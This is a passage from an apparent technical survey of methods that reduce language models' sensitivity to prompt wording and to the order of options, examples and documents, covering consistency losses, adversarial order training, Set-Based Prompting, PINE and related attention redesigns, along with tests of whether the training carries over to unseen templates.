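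In a later independent comparison, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), PPCL improved consistency only on data similar to its training data. Even there, it did so less reliably than CoIN improved the measure that CoIN targets.

When the options are reordered, these penalties have to compare the probability of each answer, whatever its letter. If the correct answer, mercury, moves from B to D, a penalty for differences in the letters' probabilities would push the model to choose the same letter both times.

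Adversarial training replaces the average over presentations with the maximum. In the notation of the augmented loss, with templates t and orders o, it minimises

Worst-case loss = (1/N) Σ max over t and o of [ −log P( y(q, t, o) | x(q, t, o) ) ], summed over all N questions q

Training alternates between finding the presentation of each question with the highest loss and adjusting the model to lower that loss. It has to keep searching because the worst presentation changes as the model improves.

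Minimizing the worst loss across a question's presentations is close to maximizing robust accuracy. If that loss is below log 2, the correct answer has a probability above 0.5 in every presentation, so the model gets all of them right. A low average loss doesn't guarantee this. The worst presentation is hard to find, though, because ten options have more than 3.6 million orders. The search will also tend to find broken presentations, such as an order in which "Both A and B" no longer makes sense, and the model would then train on a wrong answer.

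### Where the objectives disagree

Suppose three models answer the metal question in four orders and divide all their probability between mercury and zinc. The consistency penalty in the table is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence over all pairs of orders.

| Model | Probability of mercury in the four orders | Average loss | Worst loss | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
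| Steady | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Steadily wrong | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0 |

The uneven model has the lower average loss, although it wrongly answers zinc in the fourth order. The steady model has a much lower worst-case loss. It also has the lower loss when the consistency penalty is added to the average, but only if λ is above about 0.37. With a smaller λ, the uneven model's high confidence in the other three orders outweighs its failure in the fourth.

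A model that gives the same wrong answer to every presentation of a question incurs no consistency penalty, so a consistency loss needs to be combined with the ordinary loss or some other source of good answers. Training can also reduce the penalty by making the model worse on the presentations it handles well, because the penalty falls whenever answers become more alike, even if they become less accurate.

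### Training against wrong pairs of letters and options

Xue and colleagues began by measuring the bias that ordinary fine-tuning leaves behind. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B on MMLU's training questions, then moved every correct answer in the test to one letter at a time. Their measure is

Bias = (1/K) Σ |Accᵢ − Acc₀|, summed over the K letters

where Acc₀ is accuracy on the original test and Accᵢ is accuracy with every correct answer at letter i. The fine-tuned 7B model scored 54.6% on the original test, 65.7% with the correct answers at A and 45.6% with them at B. Its bias was 7.7 points.

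They suspected that the model often recognises the right content but attaches the wrong letter to it. They first trained the model to write the letter and the option's text together, as in "B. Mercury". Bias fell to 4.7 points in the 7B model but rose from 3.8 to 5.6 in the 13B one. Giving the letter more weight in the loss brought bias in both models to about 3 points.

Their final method also shows the model a wrong pair, such as "B. Zinc", and adds the penalty

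max(0, ℓ − log λ)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the wrong pair. In this formula λ is a small threshold, and once the wrong pair's probability falls below it, the penalty is zero.

The last column of the table measures stability more directly. For each question, Xue and colleagues found the option that the model chose most often across all 24 orders and calculated the share of orders in which it chose that option.

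| Model and training | Bias | Accuracy | Accuracy at the worst letter | Agreement across orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, ordinary | 7.7 | 54.6% | 45.6% | 78.9% |
| LLaMA2-7B, wrong pairs | 2.7 | 55.0% | 49.5% | 80.8% |
| LLaMA2-13B, ordinary | 3.8 | 59.2% | 54.8% | 80.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B, wrong pairs | 3.0 | 60.0% | 56.8% | 81.0% |

Training cut the smaller model's bias by nearly two thirds without reducing its accuracy, but agreement across orders rose by only 1.9 points. The model still departed from its usual answer in about a fifth of the orders. The training seems to have removed a general preference for certain letters but left most of the preferences that vary by question.

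It is also unclear whether the special penalty caused the improvement. When Xue and colleagues instead added one randomly shuffled copy of each question, using about the same compute, the 7B model's bias fell to the same 2.7 points. Its accuracy was 54.3%, 0.7 points lower than with the penalty.

The method's good results also depend on starting with models already trained with the extra weight on letters. The penalty left a bias of 7.9 points when applied directly to the original LLaMA2-7B. It left 6.5 points when applied to the 13B model after ordinary fine-tuning, more than that model had before.

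### Aligning different orders of solved examples

The order of the solved examples in a prompt often affects the model's answer, though it should not. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) traces the effect to causal attention, which lets only the last example use information from all the others.

Their method, InfoAC, combines a contrastive loss with a consistency loss. The contrastive loss takes an example's representation when it stands early in the list and moves it towards the one that an untrained copy of the model computes when the same example stands last. The consistency loss uses the representation from which the model produces its answer. If hᵢ is that representation under order i, and h̄ is the average over the sampled orders, the penalty is

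Consistency loss = Σ (1 − cos(hᵢ, h̄)), summed over the sampled orders

Pulling these representations together is safe here, because the correct answer is the same in every order of the examples.

Xiang and colleagues tested four Llama 2 and Vicuna models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, using 20 random orders for each question. Among the questions where a model's most common answer was right, they measured the share that it got wrong in at least one order. The table gives this share for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

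| Task | Before | Contrastive loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the sentiment of film reviews | 56.6% | 27.1% | 15.9% |
| Spotting duplicate questions | 74.9% | 37.1% | 9.5% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 37.9% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| Rounding a number | 35.3% | 13.9% | 9.9% |

These are among the largest reductions any training method has achieved. The training data contained no correct answers to the test questions or to the practice questions used in their place, so the improvement can't come from learning those answers. In Khan and L's experiment, by contrast, most of the drop in flips came from learning the task.

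The accuracy of the most common answer hardly changed, rising from 50.1% to 51.8% on film reviews and from 20.5% to 20.8% on rounding. The model therefore became much steadier on the number tasks while still getting most questions wrong. The measure also leaves out questions on which the most common answer was wrong. A model may have become steadier on those too, which would be of little use.

### Teaching weak positions from strong ones

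A model can also learn from the answers it gives when the prompt is arranged favourably. In *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) call this idea Pos2Distill and apply it to questions that come with 20 documents, one of which contains the answer. Models tend to do best when that document comes first. Pos2Distill records the model's answer in that arrangement and the probabilities it gave to each token. It then moves the document and trains the model to reproduce those probabilities.

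The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a one-way relative of the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

KL(P_first ‖ Pᵢ) = Σ P_first(y) log( P_first(y) / Pᵢ(y) ), summed over the possible next tokens y

where Pᵢ comes from the model in training with the document at position i. P_first comes from a frozen copy, so training cannot lower the penalty by making the teacher worse.

Positions with a higher average loss also get more weight. If Lᵢ is the average loss at position i, its share of the weight is exp(Lᵢ) / Σ exp(Lⱼ). For two positions with losses of 0.2 and 1.2, the shares are 27% and 73%. This weighting lies between an average, which would weight both equally, and adversarial training, which would use only the harder one. A final term, the anchor, protects performance when the document comes first.

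The table shows what each part contributed for Qwen1.5-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| Training | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 57.3% | 56.9% | 57.3% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| KL penalty | 61.7% | 64.3% | 65.6% | 66.4% | 67.6% | 65.1% |
| KL penalty and weights | 64.5% | 66.5% | 67.8% | 67.3% | 67.4% | 66.7% |
| KL penalty, weights and anchor | 69.9% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 68.4% |

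The gap between the best and worst positions fell from 16.7 points to 2.6. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average only to 62.2%. At the first position, however, scores fell by almost 12 points with the KL penalty alone and by 3.7 with the full method, so someone who can always put the right document first would do better with the original model.

The method needs little data. Training on 250 examples raised Mistral-7B's average across the positions from 64.8% to 70.2%. The method also works on larger models, which start with less bias. For Qwen2.5-32B, given 30 documents, the gap on Natural Questions fell from 7.0 points to 3.8.

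For questions that require two documents, Wang and colleagues use a simpler version. They have the model write out its reasoning with both documents at the end of the list, where it tends to reason best, and then train it on that reasoning with the documents in other positions. Qwen2.5-7B's gap across 12 arrangements fell from 11.6 points to 4.8, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 4.4 to 3.4.

LongFaith, another method that fine-tuned the model on written reasoning, raised Llama's accuracy with adjacent documents from 14.8% to 45.5%, but its gap grew from 4.4 points to 5.9. Accuracy improved everywhere while the model became more sensitive to position, which illustrates the objection to average losses. All these experiments move documents, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on answer options.

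### Training against hard orders

*PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial training to make models less sensitive to the order of solved examples in the prompt. Average scores can hide this sensitivity. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B's average score rose from 57.3 to 59.7 when the prompt went from two examples to four, but its score under the worst order fell from 49.4 to 30.6. Part of that drop comes from taking the worst of 24 possible orders instead of two.

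PEARL uses a second, smaller network to propose hard orders during training, so it doesn't have to test every order. This network reads the examples and the question, and scores how much harder the question might become if each pair of examples swapped places. It arranges the scores in a grid, divides each row by its total, then each column by its total, and repeats until every row and column adds up to one. Each entry in the grid is then the chance that a particular example goes in a particular place, and the network uses these chances to draw an order.

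The two networks train against each other:

min over θ, max over φ of [ L(θ, φ) − β × H(φ) ]

θ is the language model's parameters and φ is the proposing network's. L is the language model's loss under the proposed orders. H is the entropy of the grid, which is high when the grid is blurred. Without the entropy term, the proposing network could raise the loss by blending the examples instead of reordering them. PEARL discards the proposing network after training, so running the language model takes no more compute than before.

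Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 13 tasks and tested it on four others, with 100 questions each. The scores in the table measure word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100, for prompts with four examples. They tried all 24 orders of the examples to find the worst one.

| Training | Average over orders | Worst order | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.7 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
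| Random shuffling of the examples | 57.7 | 31.8 | 25.9 |
| Average loss over several sets of examples | 56.0 | 32.4 | 23.6 |
| InfoAC | 58.6 | 33.0 | 25.6 |
| PEARL | 63.1 | 39.6 | 23.5 |

PEARL has the best average and the best worst case, so there was no trade-off between them in this experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest that a capable model soon learns all it can from random orders and gains more from hard ones. But the gap of 23.5 points is still very large, and almost the same as with training on the average loss over several sets of examples. Here PEARL mainly raised scores under both good and bad orders, which is valuable but does not remove the sensitivity.

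The advantage also varied by task. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, random shuffling matched PEARL's worst-case score of 52.0. With 100 questions per task, small differences could be due to chance.

InfoAC did much worse here than in Xiang and colleagues' own tests, raising the worst-case score by only 2.4 points and slightly lowering the average. Xiang and colleagues trained and tested on the same task, while Chen and colleagues tested on new tasks, so InfoAC's stability may not transfer easily. The two studies also use different measures, and a few bad orders can ruin a worst-case score even when most orders agree.

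In a simpler experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to infer linear functions from examples. With five examples, PEARL cut the worst-case error from 5.03 to 1.33 and the average error from 1.28 to 0.87. Adversarial training can therefore nearly close the gap between worst-case and average error when the task is narrow and training can cover it thoroughly.

### Extra cost and overlap with training

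These methods add computation during training but none when the model is in use. PPCL, for example, processes a second version of each request. The table compares the extra work in the other experiments with how much their tests differed from training.

| Method | Extra work in training | Perturbation in the test | Did training vary the same thing? | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
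| Xue and colleagues' wrong pairs | One wrong pair per question, after an earlier round of fine-tuning | Correct answer moved to one letter | Partly, through wrong options under random letters | Questions |
| InfoAC | Eight orders per batch and a frozen copy of the model; most runs took under four hours | Random orders of solved examples | Yes | Questions; in some tests, other examples or 4 to 50 of them instead of 10 |
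| Pos2Distill | About four to six positions per question and a frozen copy | Position of the documents | Yes | Questions; in some tests, up to 50 documents instead of 20 |
| PEARL | A second network with a twentieth as many trainable parameters | Every order of the solved examples | Yes | Whole tasks; in some tests, up to 64 examples instead of 5 |

The gains often persisted with longer prompts. With 50 documents, Pos2Distill reduced Mistral-7B's gap from 17.8 points to 3.0. InfoAC weakened more, but with 50 film reviews in the prompt instead of 10, it still reduced the smaller Llama model's share of unstable questions from 64.3% to 38.5%.

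But a longer list is still the same kind of perturbation. Adversarial training searches for the worst case only among the presentations its designers include, and unlike some redesigned forms of attention, it offers no guarantee even for those. None of these four experiments tested a model on a different kind of perturbation from the one it was trained on, such as reworded instructions after training on shuffled examples.

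## The case for changing the attention mechanism

Every training method so far adjusts a model's weights but not its architecture, which makes order matter through causal attention and through position encodings, which mark where each token is. The model therefore does a different calculation for each of the 24 possible orders of four options, and training can only bring the results closer together. In *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, Amit (2026) objects that shuffled training offers no guarantee while the model still has access to the order.

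Removing the position encodings is not enough to make a model ignore the order of its input. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, cite a proof that causal attention alone lets a model reconstruct that order. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B without position encodings, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge averaged 35.7% over all orders, but its robust accuracy was 14.8%.

### Does "no guarantee" mean "cannot be learned"?

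A model might learn to ignore the order of the options, though nothing guarantees it. It would have to give almost no weight to the other options while processing each one, and almost none to position when comparing them, which causal attention allows. A good approximation could be enough. The flip rate doesn't need to be exactly zero, since even identical runs can disagree.

How good it has to be depends on the questions. Suppose reordering moves each option's score by at most ε from its average over all orders. The gap between two options can then change by at most 2ε, so the answer can flip only if

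average gap between the best option and a rival ≤ 2ε

With ε = 0.1, the answer to a question with a gap of 0.5 cannot flip, but the answer to one with a gap of 0.15 can. Training can shrink ε, but on a test where many questions have small gaps, some answers will keep flipping until ε is tiny.

Results from Liu and colleagues fit this. They tested two passes of shuffled training on MASSIVE, where a model matches a request to an intent. With four options, robust accuracy was 0.6 points below average accuracy. With 60 options, it was 11.8 points below. On MMLU, which has four options per question but harder questions, the gap was 8.2 points.

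Making models larger has not solved the problem alone either. Liu and colleagues also tested ten existing decision models. On MMLU-Pro, Mammoth (27 billion parameters) lost only about 3 points less to reordering than d3-nano (2.2 billion). In the worst case, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options, but only 44.2% with 151.

Training against hard orders nearly closed the gap on a narrow task with a small GPT-2 model, so the claim that insensitivity to order cannot be learned is too strong. But on hard questions and long lists, none of the training methods tested has brought the gap close to zero.

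### Set-Based Prompting

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, proposed a way to make the calculation itself the same for every order, without changing the model's weights. Their method, Set-Based Prompting, has three steps:

1. The user marks where each option begins and ends.
2. The program gives every option the same starting position. The text after the options continues from the end of the longest one.
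3. The program lets each option draw on the question and on its own earlier tokens, but not on the other options. The text after the options can draw on everything.

The table shows a prompt with two options, treating each entry as one token.

| Token | Ordinary position | Ordinary access | Set-based position | Set-based access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1 | itself | 1 | itself |
| Zinc | 2 | question, itself | 2 | question, itself |
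| Mercury | 3 | question, zinc, itself | 2 | question, itself |
| Answer: | 4 | all four | 3 | all four |

Swapping the two metals changes the ordinary columns. Mercury moves to position 2 and loses access to zinc, while zinc moves to position 3 and gains access to mercury. The set-based columns stay the same for each metal.

The model reaches its answer at the last token, where attention computes a weighted sum:

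Output = Σ αⱼvⱼ, summed over all tokens j

Here vⱼ is the information from token j, and αⱼ is its weight, which depends on the token's content and position. Suppose content alone would give mercury a weight of 3 and zinc a weight of 2, before the model scales the weights to add up to one. Suppose also that an ordinary model halves the weight of the metal further from the end. With zinc first, the weights are 1 for zinc and 3 for mercury. With mercury first, they are 1.5 for mercury and 2 for zinc, so zinc now has the larger weight. Under Set-Based Prompting, both metals are the same distance from the end, so mercury's weight is 3 and zinc's is 2 in either order. Swapping the metals then only swaps two terms in a sum, which leaves the total unchanged.

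The model's other operations handle each token separately, so they cannot restore the order. Each layer passes the same values to the next, and the final probabilities are identical.

Both changes are necessary. Amit tested them in Gemma 3 1B, where the ordinary model had a flip rate of 8.3%. Isolating the options alone reduced it to 3.8%, while sharing the positions alone raised it to 12.2%. Together they reduced it to 0.1%. The rate stayed near zero even without shuffled training, so the stability came from the architecture.

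The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured the effect of this rounding in models that take images and text. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B 75 questions, with the answer options in all 24 orders. The ordinary model gave the same answer in every order on 37 questions, and the model with shared positions and isolated options did so on 70. With either more precise 32-bit arithmetic or a fixed order of addition, the modified model did so on all 75.

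### What it costs a model that never trained on it

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested eight models on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. They removed the option letters and compared the probabilities of the options' full texts. For most models, accuracy with Set-Based Prompting fell within the range of accuracies from two ordinary orders. Only Llama-3-8B-Instruct did worse. When they tried all 24 orders on MMLU, its accuracy with Set-Based Prompting was no better than in its worst ordinary order.

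They suggest three reasons for such losses: the model does less computation, it can no longer compare one option with another while processing it, and the input looks unlike its training data. Results from Llama 3 give the third reason some support. The instruction-tuned version did almost no better than the original under Set-Based Prompting, although it did better with ordinary prompts. The unfamiliar format may have cancelled the benefit of the tuning.

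Set-Based Prompting is compatible with chain-of-thought prompting. Adding "Let's think step by step" moderately raised accuracy on 20 MMLU subjects, both with and without Set-Based Prompting. If the model always writes its most probable next token, its reasoning, including the order in which it discusses the options, should also be the same however the evaluator lists them, apart from rounding errors.

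### PINE: two-way attention

PINE, short for position-invariant inference, avoids isolating the options. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, let segments such as documents or candidate answers draw on one another in both directions, while attention within each segment stays causal. The segments still need positions, and PINE sets these by importance:

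Importance(D₁, D₂) = (1/|D₂|) Σ softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), summed over tokens i in D₁ and j in D₂

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the lists of numbers that attention compares, without position encodings, d is their length, and |D₂| is the number of tokens in D₂. When the model processes a document, PINE places that document last and orders the others by their importance to it, with the most important one nearest. If document 2 matters more to document 1 than document 3 does, the order for document 1 is 3, 2, 1. PINE makes a separate ranking for each document and for each token after the documents. The scores depend only on content, so the order of the documents in the prompt never affects the result.

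Wang and colleagues tested PINE without any training. Their main task was RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses. They report gains of 8 to 10 points over randomly shuffled responses in most cases on its reasoning questions. The table shows accuracy for five of their nine models. The midpoint column is the average of the two columns before it.

| Model | Better response first | Better response second | Midpoint | Random shuffle | PINE |
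|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

A random shuffle puts the better response first about half the time, so the shuffled score should be close to the midpoint of the two fixed-order scores. For three of these models, it is lower than both, which is puzzling. Compared with the midpoint, PINE raises the scores of eight of the nine models by between almost nothing and about 10 points, and lowers Qwen1.5-72B's score by about 7. PINE still helps most models, but the gains are smaller than the headline figures.

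Wang and colleagues compared PINE, which uses two-way attention between segments, with an older method that, like Set-Based Prompting, blocks attention between segments and gives them the same positions. Llama-3-8B scored 73.4% with PINE and 56.5% with the older method.

Results on the other tasks were mixed. When Llama-3-70B answered questions from 10 documents, PINE scored 1.2 points above the ordinary model's average, but with 20 documents it scored 2.0 points below. PINE improved five of six measures in a molecule-generation test, mostly by small amounts. On math problems whose conditions can be reordered, it raised accuracy by 12.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5.3% for the 110-billion-parameter one.

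PINE took about twice as long as ordinary inference to judge two responses and eight times as long with 20 documents. Wang and colleagues had not optimised their code, so an optimised version should be faster, but the sorting will always add some computation.

### Fine-tuning on the new format

If Set-Based Prompting lowers accuracy because the format is unfamiliar, training on that format should help. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, tested this with Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They fine-tuned both on 12,147 MMLU questions in the set-based format, using LoRA and the loss

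Margin loss = max(0, m − (p − n))

where p is the average log-probability per token of the correct option, n is that of the most probable wrong option, and m is 1. If mercury has −1.0 and zinc −1.2, the loss is 0.8. It reaches zero when mercury's lead grows to 1, which makes its tokens on average about 2.7 times as probable as those of its closest rival.

This training raised set-based accuracy on MMLU and on two tests the models had not trained on, CommonsenseQA (9,741 questions) and ARC-Challenge (2,582 questions). On CommonsenseQA, both models beat their own earlier "best of two" score, which counts a question as correct if the original model got it right in either of two orders. Brown and McIlroy report similar improvements on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but the MMLU result is weaker evidence because the models were trained on those questions.

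Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of loss. It fell on all three tests with the usual loss, which raises the probability of the correct text without comparing it with the wrong options. The margin loss barely harmed the models' general command of language. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better, rose from 12.66 to 12.76 for Llama-2-7B and fell from 17.04 to 15.36 for the chat version. But after training on multiple-choice questions, the chat model still wrote clearly worse summaries of financial reports in the set-based format than with ordinary prompts.

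Brown and McIlroy also fine-tuned models on ordinary prompts and found that these models did worse in the set-based format. That comparison favours the models trained on the set-based format. A fairer comparison tests each model in the format it was trained on.

### Comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning

Egressy and Stühmer ran such a comparison by fine-tuning an ordinary Gemma-2B and a Set-LLM version on the same data. Set-LLM also isolates the options and gives them shared starting positions, but it lets tokens in the rest of the prompt attend to text both before and after them. Liu and colleagues made the same comparison between an ordinary Qwen3-1.7B and a version with "tree attention", in which the options are parallel branches that share the question.

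| Model and test | Ordinary, average accuracy | Ordinary, robust accuracy | Redesigned, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, ARC-Challenge | 56.3% | 26.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-2B, CommonsenseQA | 77.9% | 68.5% | 80.2% |
| Gemma-2B, physical common sense | 84.0% | 77.3% | 85.8% |
| Gemma-2B, social common sense | 74.3% | 64.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, average of seven tests | 67.9% | 57.5% | 67.9% |

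Across five base models and four tests, Set-LLM had higher average accuracy than the ordinary version in 18 of 20 cases and beat a majority vote over the tested orders in 16. Part of this gain probably comes from reading the prompt in both directions. When Egressy and Stühmer gave Gemma-2B two-way attention but kept ordinary positions, its average accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose to 61.3%, but its robust accuracy was still only 34.5%.

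When Liu and colleagues switched the finished baseline to tree attention, its average accuracy fell by 1.1 points. A model trained with tree attention from the start was no less accurate than the baseline, though each training step took about 20% longer. Encoding each option without access to the question reduced average accuracy to 60.5%. On questions of the form "which is NOT", that design scored 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the baseline. On these tests, accuracy seems to depend much more on the options' access to the question than on their access to one another.

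Amit compared ordinary and isolated versions of three models on a test of choosing an action, with one training run for each version.

| Model | Flip rate, ordinary | Flip rate, isolated | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8.3% | 0.1% | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18.2% | 1.2% | 81.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.2% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |

On data unlike the training set, accuracy rose or fell by less than a point. The ordinary models did better on some decisions with two or many candidates, and Amit notes that causal attention can help when the right choice depends on comparing candidates directly. *LightDecision-1* (2026) describes a model designed to keep such comparisons. It encodes the options in separate branches, then combines information across them in two further attention blocks that don't use option positions, so reordering the options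 still doesn't change the probabilities.

Cheng and colleagues found a larger initial loss in models that take images. Without further training, shared positions and isolation made answers more consistent in all 24 combinations of model and test, but lowered average accuracy in 18. Isolation lowered accuracy most when the reordered parts were the image and the question, because neither could then attend to the other. Allowing attention between them raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on one such test from 56.5% to 79.9%. They then trained the redesigned models to reproduce the original models' probabilities, which recovered accuracy and beat fine-tuning on the correct answers by 2.0 to 4.2 points on average.

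Fine-tuning and redesign are therefore complementary. The redesigned architecture makes the answers stable, and fine-tuning the model helps it answer well within that architecture. Training also becomes easier, because the model no longer has to learn from examples that all 24 orders of the same four options mean the same thing.

### What a redesign leaves untreated

These methods require information about which parts of a prompt are interchangeable. A benchmark program can mark the options automatically, but a chatbot user does not usually mark anything, and the order of items may carry meaning. If a program treats the steps of a recipe or a series of dated messages as an unordered set, the model loses information it needs.

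The same problem affects some exam questions. "All of the above" depends on the order of the options, which Set-Based Prompting removes. The tokens of that option also can't attend to the other options, so the model can only resolve the phrase when it processes the text after them. An evaluator would have to reword such questions first, as Alzahrani and colleagues did before shuffling the options.

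Labeling the options with letters or numbers also breaks the guarantee. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues put numbers back in front of the options, accuracy rose, but the model could again infer the order from the numbers. Amit's example prompt also numbers the candidates, which, along with rounding, might explain the few remaining flips. An evaluator can avoid this by having the model choose an option by its text and using a program to look up the letter.

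None of these designs can remove format sensitivity. Swapping two options rearranges the same tokens, so a suitable attention rule can make the two calculations identical. Rewording an instruction or changing a separator replaces some of the tokens, and no rule about token positions or which tokens can attend to each other can make those calculations the same. A model that never changes its answer when the options are shuffled could still change it when "Answer:" becomes "Correct Answer:".

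Changing the attention rule is also hard to adopt because it requires access to the model's internal code, which users of commercial models don't have. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had to write a separate implementation for each family of models, and Liu and colleagues note that models with linear or hybrid attention would need their own versions. Without training, PINE has worked on models with up to 110 billion parameters, but the largest model trained with a redesigned attention rule in these experiments had 8 billion. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues still found order sensitivity in both commercial decision models they tested, OpenAI's Decisions API and TypeSafe AI's Jev.

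## Whether training carries over to unseen wordings and tasks

No attention rule covers reworded instructions, so training remains the main remedy for format sensitivity. But a model can't be trained on every wording its users will type. Training therefore helps much only if it also makes the model more consistent on templates that weren't in the training data, including templates for new tasks.

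### An early test with new instructions

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested whether training carries over to unseen wordings in five models trained on many tasks, with several instructions for each kind of task. They collected 319 new instructions from graduate students and compared the models' performance on these with their performance on instructions from their training data, using MMLU and 14 BIG-bench tasks.

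With the new instructions, average accuracy fell by 2.2 to 5.6 points. Sun and colleagues used likelihood scoring, so misread replies can't explain the drop. On seven BIG-bench datasets, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. The gap between familiar and new instructions did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

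The losses were much smaller on MMLU, at most 2.2 points. The new MMLU instructions produced internal representations close to those of the familiar ones, which suggests that training carries over best to wordings that resemble the training set. Across individual instructions, though, distance from the familiar ones was only weakly linked to lost accuracy.

Sun and colleagues then tried to close the gap with paraphrases written by GPT-4. Fine-tuning the whole 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on them lowered its MMLU accuracy under new instructions by 7.4 points, perhaps because about 1,000 paraphrased examples are too few for retraining a whole model. They got better results by freezing the model, training a few extra vectors placed before each prompt, and adding a consistency loss. This raised accuracy under new instructions on BIG-bench by 1.8 points for Flan-T5 and 3.7 points for Alpaca-7B.

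### New tasks with new templates

Frederic Sadrieh's master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (July 2026), is a much broader test. Sadrieh trained four models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B) on 48 datasets with about 417,000 examples. The 11 test datasets covered kinds of task absent from training, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or which noun a pronoun refers to.

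People had written 5 to 15 usable templates for each test dataset. Sadrieh checked them by hand and removed any that changed the task or had no reasonable answer. One rejected template required the model to say what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for, with "other location" as the correct answer.

Each model was trained in ten ways. Three used a single template per dataset. One shuffled together examples from all the training templates, one used a single template per batch (a group of examples processed together), as PAFT does, and one put every templated version of a question in the same batch. The other four were PPCL, which penalises differences between outputs; CoIN, which makes the representations of equivalent prompts more similar; and two new methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE.

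Sadrieh let the models write their answers and scored them with Rouge-L, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the reply in the same order. The scores below are out of 100.

### Variation within a single question

Sadrieh measured variance separately for each question. If s(q, t) is the score on question q under template t, between 0 and 1, and s̄(q) is its average over the k templates, then

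v(q) = (1/k) Σ (s(q, t) − s̄(q))², summed over all templates t

A question that a model gets right under three of four templates has a variance of 0.19. The variance is zero if the model always gets the question right or always gets it wrong. Sadrieh therefore averaged only over questions on which the model scored 0.375 or more with at least one template.

A second measure separates templates that are bad throughout from templates that are bad for particular questions:

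Interaction share = 1 − (gap between the best and worst templates' averages) / (average gap between the best and worst scores on one question)

The table shows a model that answers four questions under two templates.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | right | right | wrong | right | 0.75 |
| Template B | wrong | wrong | right | right | 0.50 |
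| Gap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The templates' averages differ by 0.25, while the average gap per question is 0.75. The interaction share is 1 − 0.25/0.75, or 67%. If template A had also been right on question 3 and template B wrong, the share would be zero, because A would never do worse than B.

Across the 11 datasets and four models, the share averaged 54%. It exceeded 70% on the ANLI inference tests and on WiC, a test of word meanings, but was 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on almost everything. Choosing a better template would therefore leave much of the sensitivity in place.

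Random guessing can produce a high share, so a high share does not show that a template systematically suits some questions. If a model guessed at random each time, its average scores would be nearly equal across templates while its answers to individual questions kept changing, which would put its share close to 100%. This may partly explain ANLI's share, since ANLI is hard for small models and has 15 templates.

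### Large gains on familiar templates, small ones on new tasks

Training on shuffled templates raised the average score on the new tasks by 1.4 to 4.1 points over training on the first template alone. Its effect on variance depended heavily on whether the model had seen the templates. In the table, "familiar" means new questions from the training tasks, in the training templates.

| Model | Familiar, one template | Familiar, shuffled | New tasks, one template | New tasks, shuffled |
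|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.066 | 0.027 (−58%) | 0.149 | 0.114 (−23%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.007 (−75%) | 0.036 | 0.031 (−14%) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.070 | 0.033 (−52%) | 0.133 | 0.124 (−7%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.025 | 0.018 (−28%) | 0.033 | 0.033 (+1%) |

The tasks differ, so the absolute variances are not comparable across the two halves. The percentage changes are more informative, and they show that most of the stability gained in training did not carry over to new tasks. Even the 23% reduction for Llama-3.2-1B depends on which version the shuffled one is compared with, because a version trained only on the third template had a lower variance (0.103) than the shuffled version.

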